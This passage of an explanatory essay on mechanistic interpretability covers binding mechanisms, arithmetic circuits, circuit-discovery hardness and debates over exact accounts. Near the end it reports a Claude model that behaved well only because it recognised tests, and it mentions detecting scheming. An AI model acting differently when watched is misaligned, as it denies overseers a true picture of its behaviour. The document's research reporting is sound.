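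Whether two inputs belong to the same case also depends on the level of detail. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares the parts of language models that matter for individual examples of a task. At the level of whole components, such as attention heads, mostly the same parts recur from one example to the next. But removing the components found for one task harms an unrelated task about as much as the original one, so a description at this level barely distinguishes between tasks. Circuits made of individual neurons are specific to a task, but only a small part of each example's circuit recurs across examples, so a description at this level comes close to needing a separate account for every input.

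*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for the task of naming the person who receives an object. The circuits for individual prompts form distinct clusters, and the same attention heads receive different signals in different clusters. When given the task in several languages, the models reused components, but the signals between those components were often specific to one language. Describing only the components would therefore make several mechanisms look like one.

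A high score for a single account also doesn't show that the network uses one algorithm for all inputs. In another experiment, Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit using an equal mixture of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. In Llama 3.1 8B, this joint circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, at least as well as the circuits found for each task alone. Yet the addition circuit scored −0.17 on the boxes, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. Of the connections in the joint circuit, 15% appeared only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 28% in both. The search had combined two mechanisms, but it was impossible to tell this from the joint circuit's scores alone.

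The combined model of GPT-2's addition is therefore a single algorithm in a formal sense, but we learn little about the network from this. The model has no short rule for sorting inputs into groups, no test of whether the network makes the same distinction, and no predictions for swaps between groups. For now, it is best read as a list of several simple algorithms and the inputs on which each one holds.

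## Several mechanisms at work on the same input

Using different algorithms to describe different inputs can fix a description of a network only if the network uses one algorithm at a time. A network might instead run several mechanisms on every input and add up their contributions to the score of each possible answer.

Suppose mechanism A gives 3 points to the answer it supports, and B and C each give 2 points to theirs. On an ordinary input, all three support "tea", which gets 7 points. Researchers then use swaps to make some of them support "jam" instead. The table compares this network with one that has the same three mechanisms but uses only A on this input.

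| Mechanisms changed to favour "jam" | Voting network | Network that uses only A |
|---|---|---|
| Only A | tea, by 4 to 3 | jam |
| Only B, or only C | tea, by 5 to 2 | tea |
| B and C together | jam, by 4 to 3 | tea |

In the voting network, the three mechanisms determine the answer together, so if we assign this input to only one of them, we will wrongly predict the result of at least one of these swaps. An accurate account has to include all three mechanisms and their weights.

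### Who loves pie?

After reading "Ann loves pie", a language model can answer the question "Who loves pie?" only if it has linked the two words. Researchers call this binding. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, describe three ways in which a model could find the answer in "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie":

- The positional mechanism works out that "pie" is in the second clause, then retrieves the name from the second clause.
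- The lexical mechanism looks for the clause that contains "pie" and retrieves the name from it.
- The reflexive mechanism follows a direct pointer to "Ann".

The lexical mechanism cannot answer this question, but the reflexive one can. A language model processes text from left to right, so the vector for "Ann" contains nothing about "pie", which comes later, and a search for "pie" will not find that vector. However, when the model reaches "pie", it can store a pointer to "Ann". The word "pie" in the question then retrieves this pointer, which leads back to "Ann".

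In an ordinary run, every mechanism that works gives the same answer. To tell them apart, the researchers designed pairs of inputs such as this one:

| | Base input | Source input |
|---|---|---|
| First clause | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Second clause | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Third clause | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Fourth clause | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

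They copied the last token's running vector from the source run into the base run, at the last layer before the model retrieves its answer. Each mechanism then predicts a different drink or food:

| What the model uses from the copied vector | Value on the source | Answer on the base |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the clause | second | jam |
| Name in the question | Ann | ale |
| Pointer to the answer | pie | pie |
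| Nothing | none | tea |

"Pie" is also the source input's answer, so the model might output it because the copied vector already contained the answer. The researchers tested this with sources whose answer, such as "cod", did not appear in the base. The model did not output "cod" after a swap at the chosen layer, but it did after a swap one layer later. The vector at the chosen layer therefore held a pointer to the answer word, which the model could not follow when the base lacked that word.

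Earlier studies, mostly of texts with two or three clauses, had explained binding by the positional mechanism alone. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used up to 20 clauses. In Gemma-2 2B, the positional mechanism controlled the answer when it pointed to the first or last clause, but it accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle of the list. Many of the other answers came from clauses near the one it pointed to, which suggests that the model's positional information was imprecise. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms were most influential in the middle. The researchers found the same pattern in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

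### A formula for the votes

Their combined model gives each clause *i* a score, which determines the probability that the model answers with the word from that clause:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P,\ \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,[i=i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,[i=i_R]$$

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the clauses that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. In the example above, they are 2, 1 and 3. An equation in square brackets equals 1 if it is true and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive mechanisms each add to the score of a single clause. The positional term is a bell curve centred on i_P, so it also adds to the scores of neighbouring clauses. Its width σ depends on the position and is usually greatest in the middle of the list. The lexical and reflexive weights also depend on position. With 20 clauses, the formula has 44 numbers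 to learn.

Pîslar and colleagues' combined models select one algorithm for each input, whereas this model uses all three every time. A similarity score measured how closely its probabilities matched those of Gemma-2 2B, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical probabilities. Each clause in this test named a person, a style of music and an instrument, and the question could ask for any of them.

| Account | Asked for person | Asked for style | Asked for instrument |
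|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the positional mechanism | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the lexical mechanism | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive mechanism | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Positional only, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Positional only, exact clause | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every clause | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

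The ablations fit the explanation of the reflexive mechanism. This mechanism matters most for the person, who comes first in the clause, and hardly at all for the instrument, which comes last. The reverse is true of the lexical mechanism.

The previously accepted account, which uses the exact clause, averages 0.44, which is worse than the 0.50 of a uniform guess. It puts all its probability on one clause, so it gets no credit when the model picks the clause next to it. With a bell curve instead, the positional mechanism alone averages 0.76. Adding the other two mechanisms raises the average to 0.95, so more than half of the total improvement comes from allowing the position to be imprecise.

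### What the averages hide

Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran 150 swaps for each of the 8,000 combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R, and averaged the model's probabilities over each set of 150. They fitted the formula to 70% of these averages and tested it on some of the rest. The similarity of 0.95 therefore measures how closely the formula matches the averaged probabilities, not the percentage of the model's answers that it predicts.

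An average of this kind can't show whether a network votes or switches. Suppose the average probability is 50% for "jam" and 50% for "ale". The model may have given both words 50% after every swap, as a voting network could. Or it may have given "jam" 100% after half the swaps and "ale" 100% after the other half, as a switching network would. The formula fits the average equally well in both cases, but in the switching network it would be wrong about every swap.

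Another experiment gives some evidence of voting. When the base input lacked the words that the lexical and reflexive mechanisms needed, the model used the positional mechanism instead. The copied vector must therefore have contained positional information all along, so the model had not yet selected one mechanism and discarded the others. A later layer could still do so.

The votes also interact, so their combined effect is not a simple sum. When the lexical and positional mechanisms point to nearby clauses, the lexical vote gets stronger and the positional one weaker. The reflexive vote suppresses a nearby lexical one. The formula fits the averages well but has no terms for these effects, which the same study measured.

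Researchers could learn more by breaking down the model's computation on a single input. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for doing this with attention. The method takes the score that determines how much one token attends to another and splits it into contributions from separate features, including features used for binding, plus an unexplained remainder. If two mechanisms contributed to the same score on the same input, that would be direct evidence of voting. However, someone has to define each feature in advance, and the model may divide up the information differently.

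### Longer texts and newer models

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also inserted filler between the clauses, such as "this is a known fact", which gave the model nothing new to bind. Each mechanism's share stayed much the same as the text grew to about ten times its original length. With still more filler, the lexical mechanism weakened, and the positional one gained slightly but became less precise. At about 10,000 tokens of filler, almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, apart from the first clause. The researchers suggest this could explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

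The formula has no term for the length of the text, so weights learned from short texts would not carry over to very long ones. But when the researchers padded shorter lists to the length of a 20-clause list, the results still depended more on the number of clauses than on length.

Newer models may use other mechanisms besides these three. *Mixing Mechanisms* covers models released in 2024. *Slot Machines* (2026) reports that language models keep information about the current entity and the previous one in largely separate directions of the same vector. The models it studied could make only limited use of the information about the previous entity. Newer frontier models can do a task that requires this information, which suggests they have more sophisticated ways of binding.

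### Adding by rules of thumb

Language models also seem to do arithmetic by combining small contributions from many neurons. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined the neurons that language models use for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In Llama 3 8B, one neuron is highly active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of those numbers. Others respond to numbers in other ranges or to even numbers. None of these rules alone can give the answer to 226 − 68, but several together can. For example, a rule for results from 150 to 180 and a rule for results ending in 8 leave 158, 168 and 178. Adding a rule for results from 140 to 165 leaves only 158.

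Nikankin and colleagues called this a "bag of heuristics". For each operation, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to get the answers right, and 91% of these neurons matched a rule that the researchers could recognise. On problems to which a rule applied, deleting all of its neurons reduced accuracy from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy on other problems fell less. This is good evidence that the neurons contribute in the way their rules suggest. But the researchers came up with the types of rule by looking at the neurons, and counted any overlap above 60% as a match. This kind of classification could have missed a simpler pattern behind the rules.

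In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) proposed such a pattern. They studied three models, two of which Nikankin and colleagues had also examined, and found that the models represent a number by its size along a line and its position on several circles, like those in the clock account of modular addition. The circles have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle with period 10, for example, numbers that are 10 apart are at the same point, so the position gives the last digit. The circle with period 2 separates odd from even numbers.

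Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models also add by rotation, as the clock does. In GPT-J, an older open model, attention first copies the two numbers to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build the representation of the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

Their evidence for the representation is strong. At some layers, nine numbers describing the sum's position on the line and circles restored the right answer better than a general 27-number statistical summary. They also replaced the inputs of about 4,600 important neurons with values calculated from the line and circles, and set the remaining neurons to their averages. GPT-J kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real values for those neurons.

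The evidence for the clock algorithm is weaker. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two rotations, and they accept that the clock may be only one of several methods the models use. The circles that represent the sum also had less influence on the answer in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, although Llama was the most accurate.

In 2025 Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two parallel pathways. One estimates the sum by combining "near 36" with "near 60" to get a number near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, the right answer. When the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in school, including carrying the 1.

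One pathway alone can't explain the answer to 36 + 59, because the approximate pathway doesn't determine the last digit and the last-digit pathway doesn't determine the tens. Claude also uses the last-digit pathway in other contexts, such as a citation where it had to give the year of a journal's volume 36 and reached 1995 with the same 6 + 9 step. Replacing this step with 9 + 9 changed the year to 1998.

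### Twenty-eight neurons

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to connect the rules of thumb with the circles. It identifies 28 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons, that perform much of the addition. Deleting them reduced accuracy from 95% to 24%. Deleting all the other neurons in the layer instead left accuracy at 86%.

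The neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron pushes the model's state in a certain direction on its group's circle, and together the pushes point to the sum's position on that circle. For 18 + 4, the groups favour the following answers:

| Period | Answers at the sum's position |
|---|---|
| 2 | all even numbers |
| 5 | 2, 7, 12, 17, 22, 27 and so on |
| 10 | 2, 12, 22, 32 and so on |
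| 20 | 2, 22, 42, 62 and so on |
| 50 | 22, 72 and so on |
| 100 | 22, 122 and so on |

The circle with period 100 is not enough on its own because neighbouring numbers are too close together on it, as in modular addition. On the circle with period 2, they are at opposite points. Only two of the 28 neurons have this period. When Feucht and colleagues deleted these two neurons in the months task, probability shifted from the right answer to its neighbours, as one would expect.

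The model uses the same neurons for questions about months, weekdays and hours. Asked for the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. The researchers confirmed this by copying part of the model's state from the question about August into an ordinary addition problem, which made the model answer 14.

These results make the two earlier accounts easier to reconcile. A neuron that responds to even sums looks like a heuristic on its own, but it is also part of a procedure that computes the sum's position on every circle. But Feucht and colleagues studied one model and mostly one layer, and they probably missed some neurons with long periods. They also had to make the circle signals ten times stronger than normal to steer the model's answers, which suggests that other signals matter too. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still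 treats a unified account of arithmetic in language models as an open problem.

### Is a bag of heuristics one algorithm?

Several mechanisms working on the same input formally make up a single algorithm, "apply every rule, add up the points for each answer and choose the answer with the most". This algorithm gives a definite prediction for any swap of the rules' results. As with a patchwork of cases, how much it explains depends on its length. It is a real simplification if one short instruction, such as "find the sum's position on each of these six circles", generates most of the rules, but it is little more than a list of neurons if each of thousands of neurons follows an unrelated rule.

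Rules that are each incomplete can still combine into an exact algorithm. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, call a cue a heuristic if relying on it alone would sometimes give the wrong answer. By that standard, adding the last digits is a heuristic, yet the addition method taught in school is an exact algorithm built from such steps. The important question is whether the rules combine into a procedure that always works.

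A network that makes mistakes could be running an exact algorithm imprecisely or relying on rules that sometimes conflict. Sasaki and colleagues tested this by asking models which of two quantities is larger. A model might convert both quantities to the same unit and compare them, or it might use heuristics that favour the larger numeral or the larger unit. These heuristics conflict for 110 cm and 1.2 m, because 110 is the larger numeral but a metre is the larger unit.

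The lengths differ by about 8% both when 110 cm is compared with 1.2 m and when 130 cm is, so an exact algorithm with random errors should do about equally well on the two pairs. A network that always picks the quantity with the larger unit will choose 1.2 m each time, which is right for 110 cm and wrong for 130 cm.

The errors of Qwen3-4B, the model in the main experiment, looked much more like the result of conflicting cues. When the two lengths were close, the true difference explained only 2% of the variation in the model's preference, while two simple cues, which numeral was larger and which unit was larger, explained 76%. Across all the pairs, including easy ones, the true difference explained 69% and the two cues 82%. These figures come from pairs that the researchers had not used to fit the predictions.

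Sasaki and colleagues also used DAS to compare several algorithms, but those results are weaker evidence for heuristics. The algorithm with the highest IIA computes

$$(\log r_1-\log r_2)+(\log s_1-\log s_2)$$

where *r* is the numeral, *s* is the size of the unit, and a positive total means that quantity 1 is larger. This is always correct. It did better than an algorithm that first converts each quantity to a common scale, which is also always correct. The swaps therefore suggest that the model compares numerals with numerals and units with units, and the case for heuristics rests on the pattern of errors. Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not identify a unique mechanism.

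Systematic errors are not always a sign of heuristics, though. When Feucht and colleagues copied the sum 14 from the months task into an addition problem, the model sometimes answered 114. The numbers 14 and 114 are at the same point on all six circles, because every period divides 100. An exact algorithm that only has to handle small sums could make this mistake when researchers copy its result into a problem that allows larger sums. A weak signal on the period-2 circle would also produce systematic errors, with answers off by one.

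To distinguish between the two explanations for addition, researchers could give the short algorithm one adjustable strength for each circle, fit those strengths to half of the problems, and then use it to predict the model's wrong answers on the other half. If adding rules for individual neurons did not improve the predictions, an exact algorithm with imprecise parts would be the better explanation. A large improvement would mean that the model relies on rules the short algorithm leaves out.

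Nikankin and colleagues found that the problems Llama 3 8B got wrong had more relevant heuristic neurons than the ones it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support. Either poorly matched rules or small inaccuracies in an otherwise exact procedure could cause that shortfall.

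## Arguments over whether large networks have a short, exact account

Researchers have not produced a short, exact account of any large language model, and they disagree about whether one exists. Some think current accounts are inexact because the methods for finding them are rough. Others think the networks themselves are irregular, so every short account must leave something out.

### The argument that one exists

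The case for a short algorithm starts from the fact that networks work on new inputs:

1. A network that answers correctly on inputs absent from its training data exploits some regularity in the task.
2. A regularity has a short description.
3. A short algorithm therefore matches the network.

The starting point is sound for a task like addition. If a network trains on 700 of the 1,000 sums of three numbers and gets the other 300 right, memorisation can't explain its success. Neither can always guessing the most common total, which would be right only 7.5% of the time.

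But a rough rule can also work on new inputs. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes a small OpenAI network that predicts whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, instead of counting brackets, and another checks whether the average is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.2. Two open brackets among eight tokens give an average of 0.25, so the network closes both. Among sixteen tokens they give 0.125, and the network closes only one. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the network would fail on long lists, and it did, as did ordinary networks of similar ability. A test on new lists of normal length would not have revealed the problem.

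In this case the rough rule is short. But a network that combines hundreds of rough rules, as language models seem to do in arithmetic, could also generalise well without a short description.

The second step is weaker because a regularity makes a description shorter than a full table of answers, but not necessarily short. Although English spelling has many patterns, a description that covers every exception is still very long. If a model has learned a million unrelated yes-or-no facts, any account that reproduces all its answers needs at least a million bits, or about 125 kilobytes.

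The last step of the argument has the biggest gap. A short description of a network's outputs may not describe its internal steps. Modular addition can be written in one line, but that line doesn't show whether a network computes it with the Clock algorithm or the Pizza algorithm. Without a further premise about how networks compute, the argument supports only a trivial model of the network's outputs.

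Paul Christiano makes a more careful case in *Returning to ARC* (2026). He relies on what the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the "no coincidence principle". If simulated billiard balls gather on one side of the table, or a search algorithm expected to succeed 1% of the time succeeds 99% of the time, there is a reason, and people have eventually found it in nearly every such case. Christiano thinks neural networks very likely have explanations of this kind too.

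However, the principle doesn't imply that the explanation is short. By ARC's standard, a full explanation may contain as many bits of surprise as training needed to select the network, and the only general upper limit on that number is the size of the weights. An explanation of a model with a trillion weights could meet this standard and still be too long for anyone to read.

### The argument that none exists

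The opposing argument starts from how training works:

1. Training rewards correct outputs, whether or not the steps that lead to them are tidy.
2. Many small, irregular contributions make the outputs slightly better, so training produces and keeps them.
3. A short algorithm leaves these contributions out, so it can't match the network exactly.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, point out that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte. They argue that if a paragraph could capture such a model, developers could probably have built a far smaller one. They also warn that compression loses the edge cases, where the risks often lie.

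This argument is convincing for a whole language model, which has learned an enormous number of unrelated facts, but much less convincing for a single task. GPT-2 small uses about 124 million weights to add three small numbers, while a pocket calculator does the same with a tiny circuit, so a far simpler system exists for that task. An account could also separate a short procedure from a long table of facts that the procedure uses. Christiano lists a similar separation, between what a model has learned about the world and its computational machinery, among ARC's most ambitious goals.

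Hendrycks and Hiscott compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by tracking individual molecules. They recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead. But causal abstraction is also a theory of high-level descriptions, so the comparison is mainly an objection to explaining networks neuron by neuron. It does count against an exact account, since descriptions of the weather in terms of fronts and pressure are only approximate.

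Training does not always preserve irregular contributions. In their 2023 study of a small network trained only on modular addition, Nanda and colleagues found that the network first memorised its training examples and later learned the circular method. Further training then removed most of what it had memorised, because the training procedure also penalised large weights. It is much less clear that this happens in a language model that learns thousands of tasks at once, and even small networks trained on a single task keep some of the structureless noise that Gross and colleagues described.

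Contributions can also look irregular because researchers describe them in the wrong terms. The arithmetic neurons in Llama 3.1 8B looked irregular until Feucht and colleagues placed them on circles. Gao and colleagues mention a more general version of this idea, the superposition hypothesis, according to which an ordinary network approximates a much larger network with few connections. Each neuron would then take part in many unrelated computations, so its activity would look messy even if every computation were tidy. If the hypothesis is correct, it explains some of the apparent noise, but the larger network might not have a short description either.

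Neither argument settles the matter. The case against rules out a paragraph-length description that exactly reproduces everything a large model does. Whether individual behaviours have short, exact accounts is an empirical question, and so far researchers have mostly tested algorithms they wrote themselves.

### Searching without a list of candidates

*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that methods that start from a hypothesis can't discover an algorithm that nobody specified in advance. A researcher who tests five hand-written algorithms and rejects them all has learned little about the algorithms that nobody wrote down. The problem is worst for tasks that people don't know how to do. It is much harder to suggest a procedure for predicting how a protein folds than one for adding two numbers.

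Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, try to learn the intermediate variables directly from activations. They assume that neurons influence one another through a small number of hidden quantities, called factors. If six neurons each influence six others, passing all that influence through one factor reduces the number of links from 36 to 12, with six leading into the factor and six leading out. The method searches for a few factors that account for how the activations depend on each other.

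Saulus and colleagues prove that, in a system with this structure, the factors form a causal abstraction. They also prove that the pattern of links determines the factors, provided each factor has at least one neuron that feeds only into it and at least one that only it influences. In most of their simulations, the recovered factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones.

They then trained five small networks to decide whether a number up to a million is divisible by 6, which a person would do by checking whether it is divisible by 2 and by 3. They used the method to search for three factors in the activations of each network's 96 neurons. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2, which is good evidence that the networks represent this property. On a more general measure of dependence, the scores were 0.55 for divisibility by 6 and 0.32 for divisibility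 by 3. Unrelated properties, such as divisibility by 7, scored at most 0.14.

The result for 3 is weak. Every multiple of 6 is also a multiple of 3, so a factor that held only the final answer would have a correlation of about 0.63 with divisibility by 3. Saulus and colleagues suggest that the networks may have learned a different strategy, perhaps one that works only up to a million. They haven't yet tested whether changing a factor changes a network's answer as predicted, and their method requires the number of factors in advance. The method found the factors without a candidate algorithm, but the researchers needed a list of familiar concepts to interpret them.

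### How hard the search can be

Even if a network has a short account, finding it might take too long. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, study this problem for circuits in multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which are also found inside transformers. One task they consider is finding a set of neurons, no larger than a given size, that reproduces the network's output on one input with all the other neurons switched off. A network with 60 neurons has about 10¹⁸ possible sets, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 36 years.

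The paper proves that the problem is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, even a method that doesn't try every possibility cannot solve every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. The table shows the results for several related problems.

| What researchers want to find | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| A small circuit that works on one input | NP-complete |
| A small circuit that works on every input | Σ₂ᵖ-complete, probably harder still |
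| The number of small circuits that work on one input | #P-complete |
| A small set of neurons whose removal changes the output on one input | NP-complete |
| A circuit for one input, with at least one neuron it can't do without | polynomial time |

Finding the smallest circuit remains hard even in networks with few layers. Accepting a slightly larger circuit doesn't remove the difficulty either, because the problem remains hard under all five kinds of approximation that Adolfi and colleagues considered.

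The difference between checking one input and checking every input matters most for exact accounts, which must hold on all inputs. A single run is enough to check a proposed circuit on one input, but checking it on every input means ruling out any case where it disagrees with the network. A network that takes 60 yes-or-no values has about 10¹⁸ possible inputs. Adolfi and colleagues think the difficulty of checking every input partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a dataset often fail on other inputs.

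These results leave open whether short accounts exist, since an account can exist and still be hard to find. They also concern the worst case, and a method that fails on some specially constructed network might work well on trained networks. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but say the evidence so far points against it. Researchers can also translate the NP-complete problems into satisfiability, a standard logic problem that existing software often handles well in practice.

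Researchers can also settle for the last problem in the table, which is easy to solve by switching off neurons one at a time until the output changes. The neurons that were on just before the change form a working circuit, and the last one switched off is essential to it. With 60 neurons this takes at most 60 runs, although the circuit may contain many unnecessary neurons. Adolfi and colleagues point out that a popular automated method, which removes components one by one if their removal has little effect, is well suited to this easier problem but unlikely to solve the harder ones.

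Researchers have continued to develop practical methods for finding circuits. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that needs roughly four times as much computation when the number of locations it examines doubles. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) develops automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees. But a circuit only shows which parts of a network matter, so someone still has to work out what algorithm those parts carry out. The hardness results don't cover that task.

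### Training networks to have simpler accounts

Researchers can also train networks that are easier to describe. Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had very few connections.

They tested the networks on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. For each task, they froze as many parts of the network as they could at their average activation while keeping the loss at 0.15, or a typical probability of about 86% for the right token. The remaining circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary networks with the same training loss.

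One of the circuits chooses between a single and a double quotation mark at the end of a string. It works in two steps:

1. An early layer computes two values for each token. One indicates whether the token is an opening quotation mark of either kind. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first value to find the opening mark, then copies the second value to the current token, where it determines the answer.

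The circuit has nine connections, and it still did the task almost perfectly when the researchers froze everything else. Performance fell sharply when they removed the circuits for the tasks they studied and left the rest of the network intact. This is strong evidence that a network trained on code in general can use a short, readable algorithm for a particular task.

The quotation-mark circuit is still not an exact account of the network. Its main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but the circuit uses only nine, and some of these components respond to other things in other contexts. Gao and colleagues also chose the three tasks they studied by hand because the circuits looked simple.

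*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this work from circuits to single weights. It reports that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in sparse transformers can be understood individually, unlike those in ordinary networks. But one weight can contribute to many circuits in different ways, so explaining the weights one by one doesn't produce a single algorithm.

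The main drawback is that making a network sparser, with the total number of weights fixed, makes it less capable. Larger networks offer a better trade-off, but Gao and colleagues have struggled to keep networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They think sparse networks are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

Sparse training also does little to explain networks that already exist, because it produces a different network from the one researchers wanted to explain. Gao and colleagues are experimenting with "bridges", learned maps that translate between the activations of an ordinary network and a sparse one. They train the sparse network and the bridges so that a run can switch from one network to the other partway through and still give the ordinary network's output. If this works, people could study the sparse network in place of the original. However,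 a bridge is a kind of alignment, so researchers would need to check that it isn't doing part of the computation. The results so far are preliminary.

### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

The lack of complete accounts has led to a dispute about what researchers should aim for. In late 2025 Neel Nanda's team gave up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks, for reasons set out in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Several of the obstacles it lists apply directly to exact accounts:

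- Networks spread features across many neurons and even across layers.
- Sparse autoencoders leave an approximation error that shows no sign of going away.
- Networks often compensate when researchers disable a part, which makes interventions hard to interpret.
- Current models write long chains of reasoning and use tools, so an algorithm for a single pass through the network covers only a small part of what they do.

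The team also argues that partial understanding is often enough. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests. Researchers then subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%, even though they had only a very incomplete idea of how the model worked. Google DeepMind does not rule out that ambitious work could succeed, but wants to judge it by its results on useful tasks. Nanda went further in an interview with Robert Wiblin and called the most ambitious version of the field probably dead.

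Leo Gao defends the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares full understanding to using a proper debugger instead of adding print statements to a program and guessing from their output. He argues that it could distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour, for example when judging whether a model is scheming, and he expects it to carry over better to future models. He accepts that full understanding may be impossible, and writes that every method currently scores zero on the strictest tests of an account that researchers can devise.

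One reader replied that full understanding is unattainable because AI models contain too much detail for a person to hold in mind, and that even a perfect answer to one question would require proof that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates it. The reader added that if the ambitious side settles for more robust answers, it is unclear how its goal differs from the pragmatic one. This is a good objection to demanding certainty about a whole model, but it is weaker against exact accounts of narrow tasks, where researchers can sometimes check every input. Another reader, a mathematician, asked whether small sets of inputs could each have their own explanation even if no single explanation covers them all. The patchwork account of GPT-2's addition suggests that this is plausible.

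*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, makes the opposite complaint, that a useful tool may not provide understanding. The Claude example supports both sides. Subtracting one direction exposed a problem that ordinary tests had missed, but it didn't reveal the algorithm the model uses to recognise when it is being tested.

ARC has the most ambitious plan for finding complete explanations, though people need not be able to read them. It hopes to find them by gradient descent, which is also how the networks are trained. This can only work if explaining a behaviour is not much harder than producing it, and Christiano puts the chance of that below 50%. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. ARC has not yet fully explained its 432-weight network, but Christiano thinks that if the approach is going to fail,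 there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

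## What a partial account entitles one to claim

Researchers currently have to work with partial accounts of large networks, whether or not exact ones exist. A partial match can fully support some claims about a network and give no support to others, depending mostly on whether a single exception would make the claim false.

### Five claims and the evidence they need

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Does it survive a partial match? |
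|---|---|---|
| Changing this activation changes the output in this way | Swaps on the inputs in question | Yes, for those inputs or as an average |
| The network represents this variable here | The activation carries the information, the network uses it, and it can be wrong | Yes, if chance or a dormant pathway doesn't explain the successes |
| The network solves the task this way | A match on every input that belongs to the task | Only for the inputs where the algorithm matches |
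| It will do so on new inputs | Tests on inputs that differ from the original ones | Only as a rate, for new inputs drawn in the same way |
| Nothing else in the network affects this behaviour | Interventions on everything outside the account | No, and even a perfect IIA isn't enough |

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's refusal of harmful requests to show what each kind of evidence supports. If the activations at some layer predict refusals, researchers can conclude that the layer contains information about refusal. If replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses, they can conclude that intervening there affects refusal under the conditions they tested. Neither result shows that they have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that this mechanism will work the same way on new jailbreaks (prompts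 designed to get around a model's safeguards).

An activation can contain information that a probe can find without representing that information. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) notes that most philosophical theories of representation also require that the activation influences behaviour in a way that suits the task, and that it can misrepresent.

The last condition means that a failure can sometimes support a claim. Suppose a network answers 32 to 17 + 25, and the activation for the carry is 0 although there is a carry. If setting the activation to 1 changes the answer to 42, the network was using it as a carry, but its value was wrong. An account that allowed no errors would have left this out.

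The claim "the network solves the task this way" covers the whole task, so one exception refutes it. A narrower claim, such as "the network solves sums without a carry this way", can still be true. It should also present the algorithm as one possible description of what the network does, because other algorithms may fit too.

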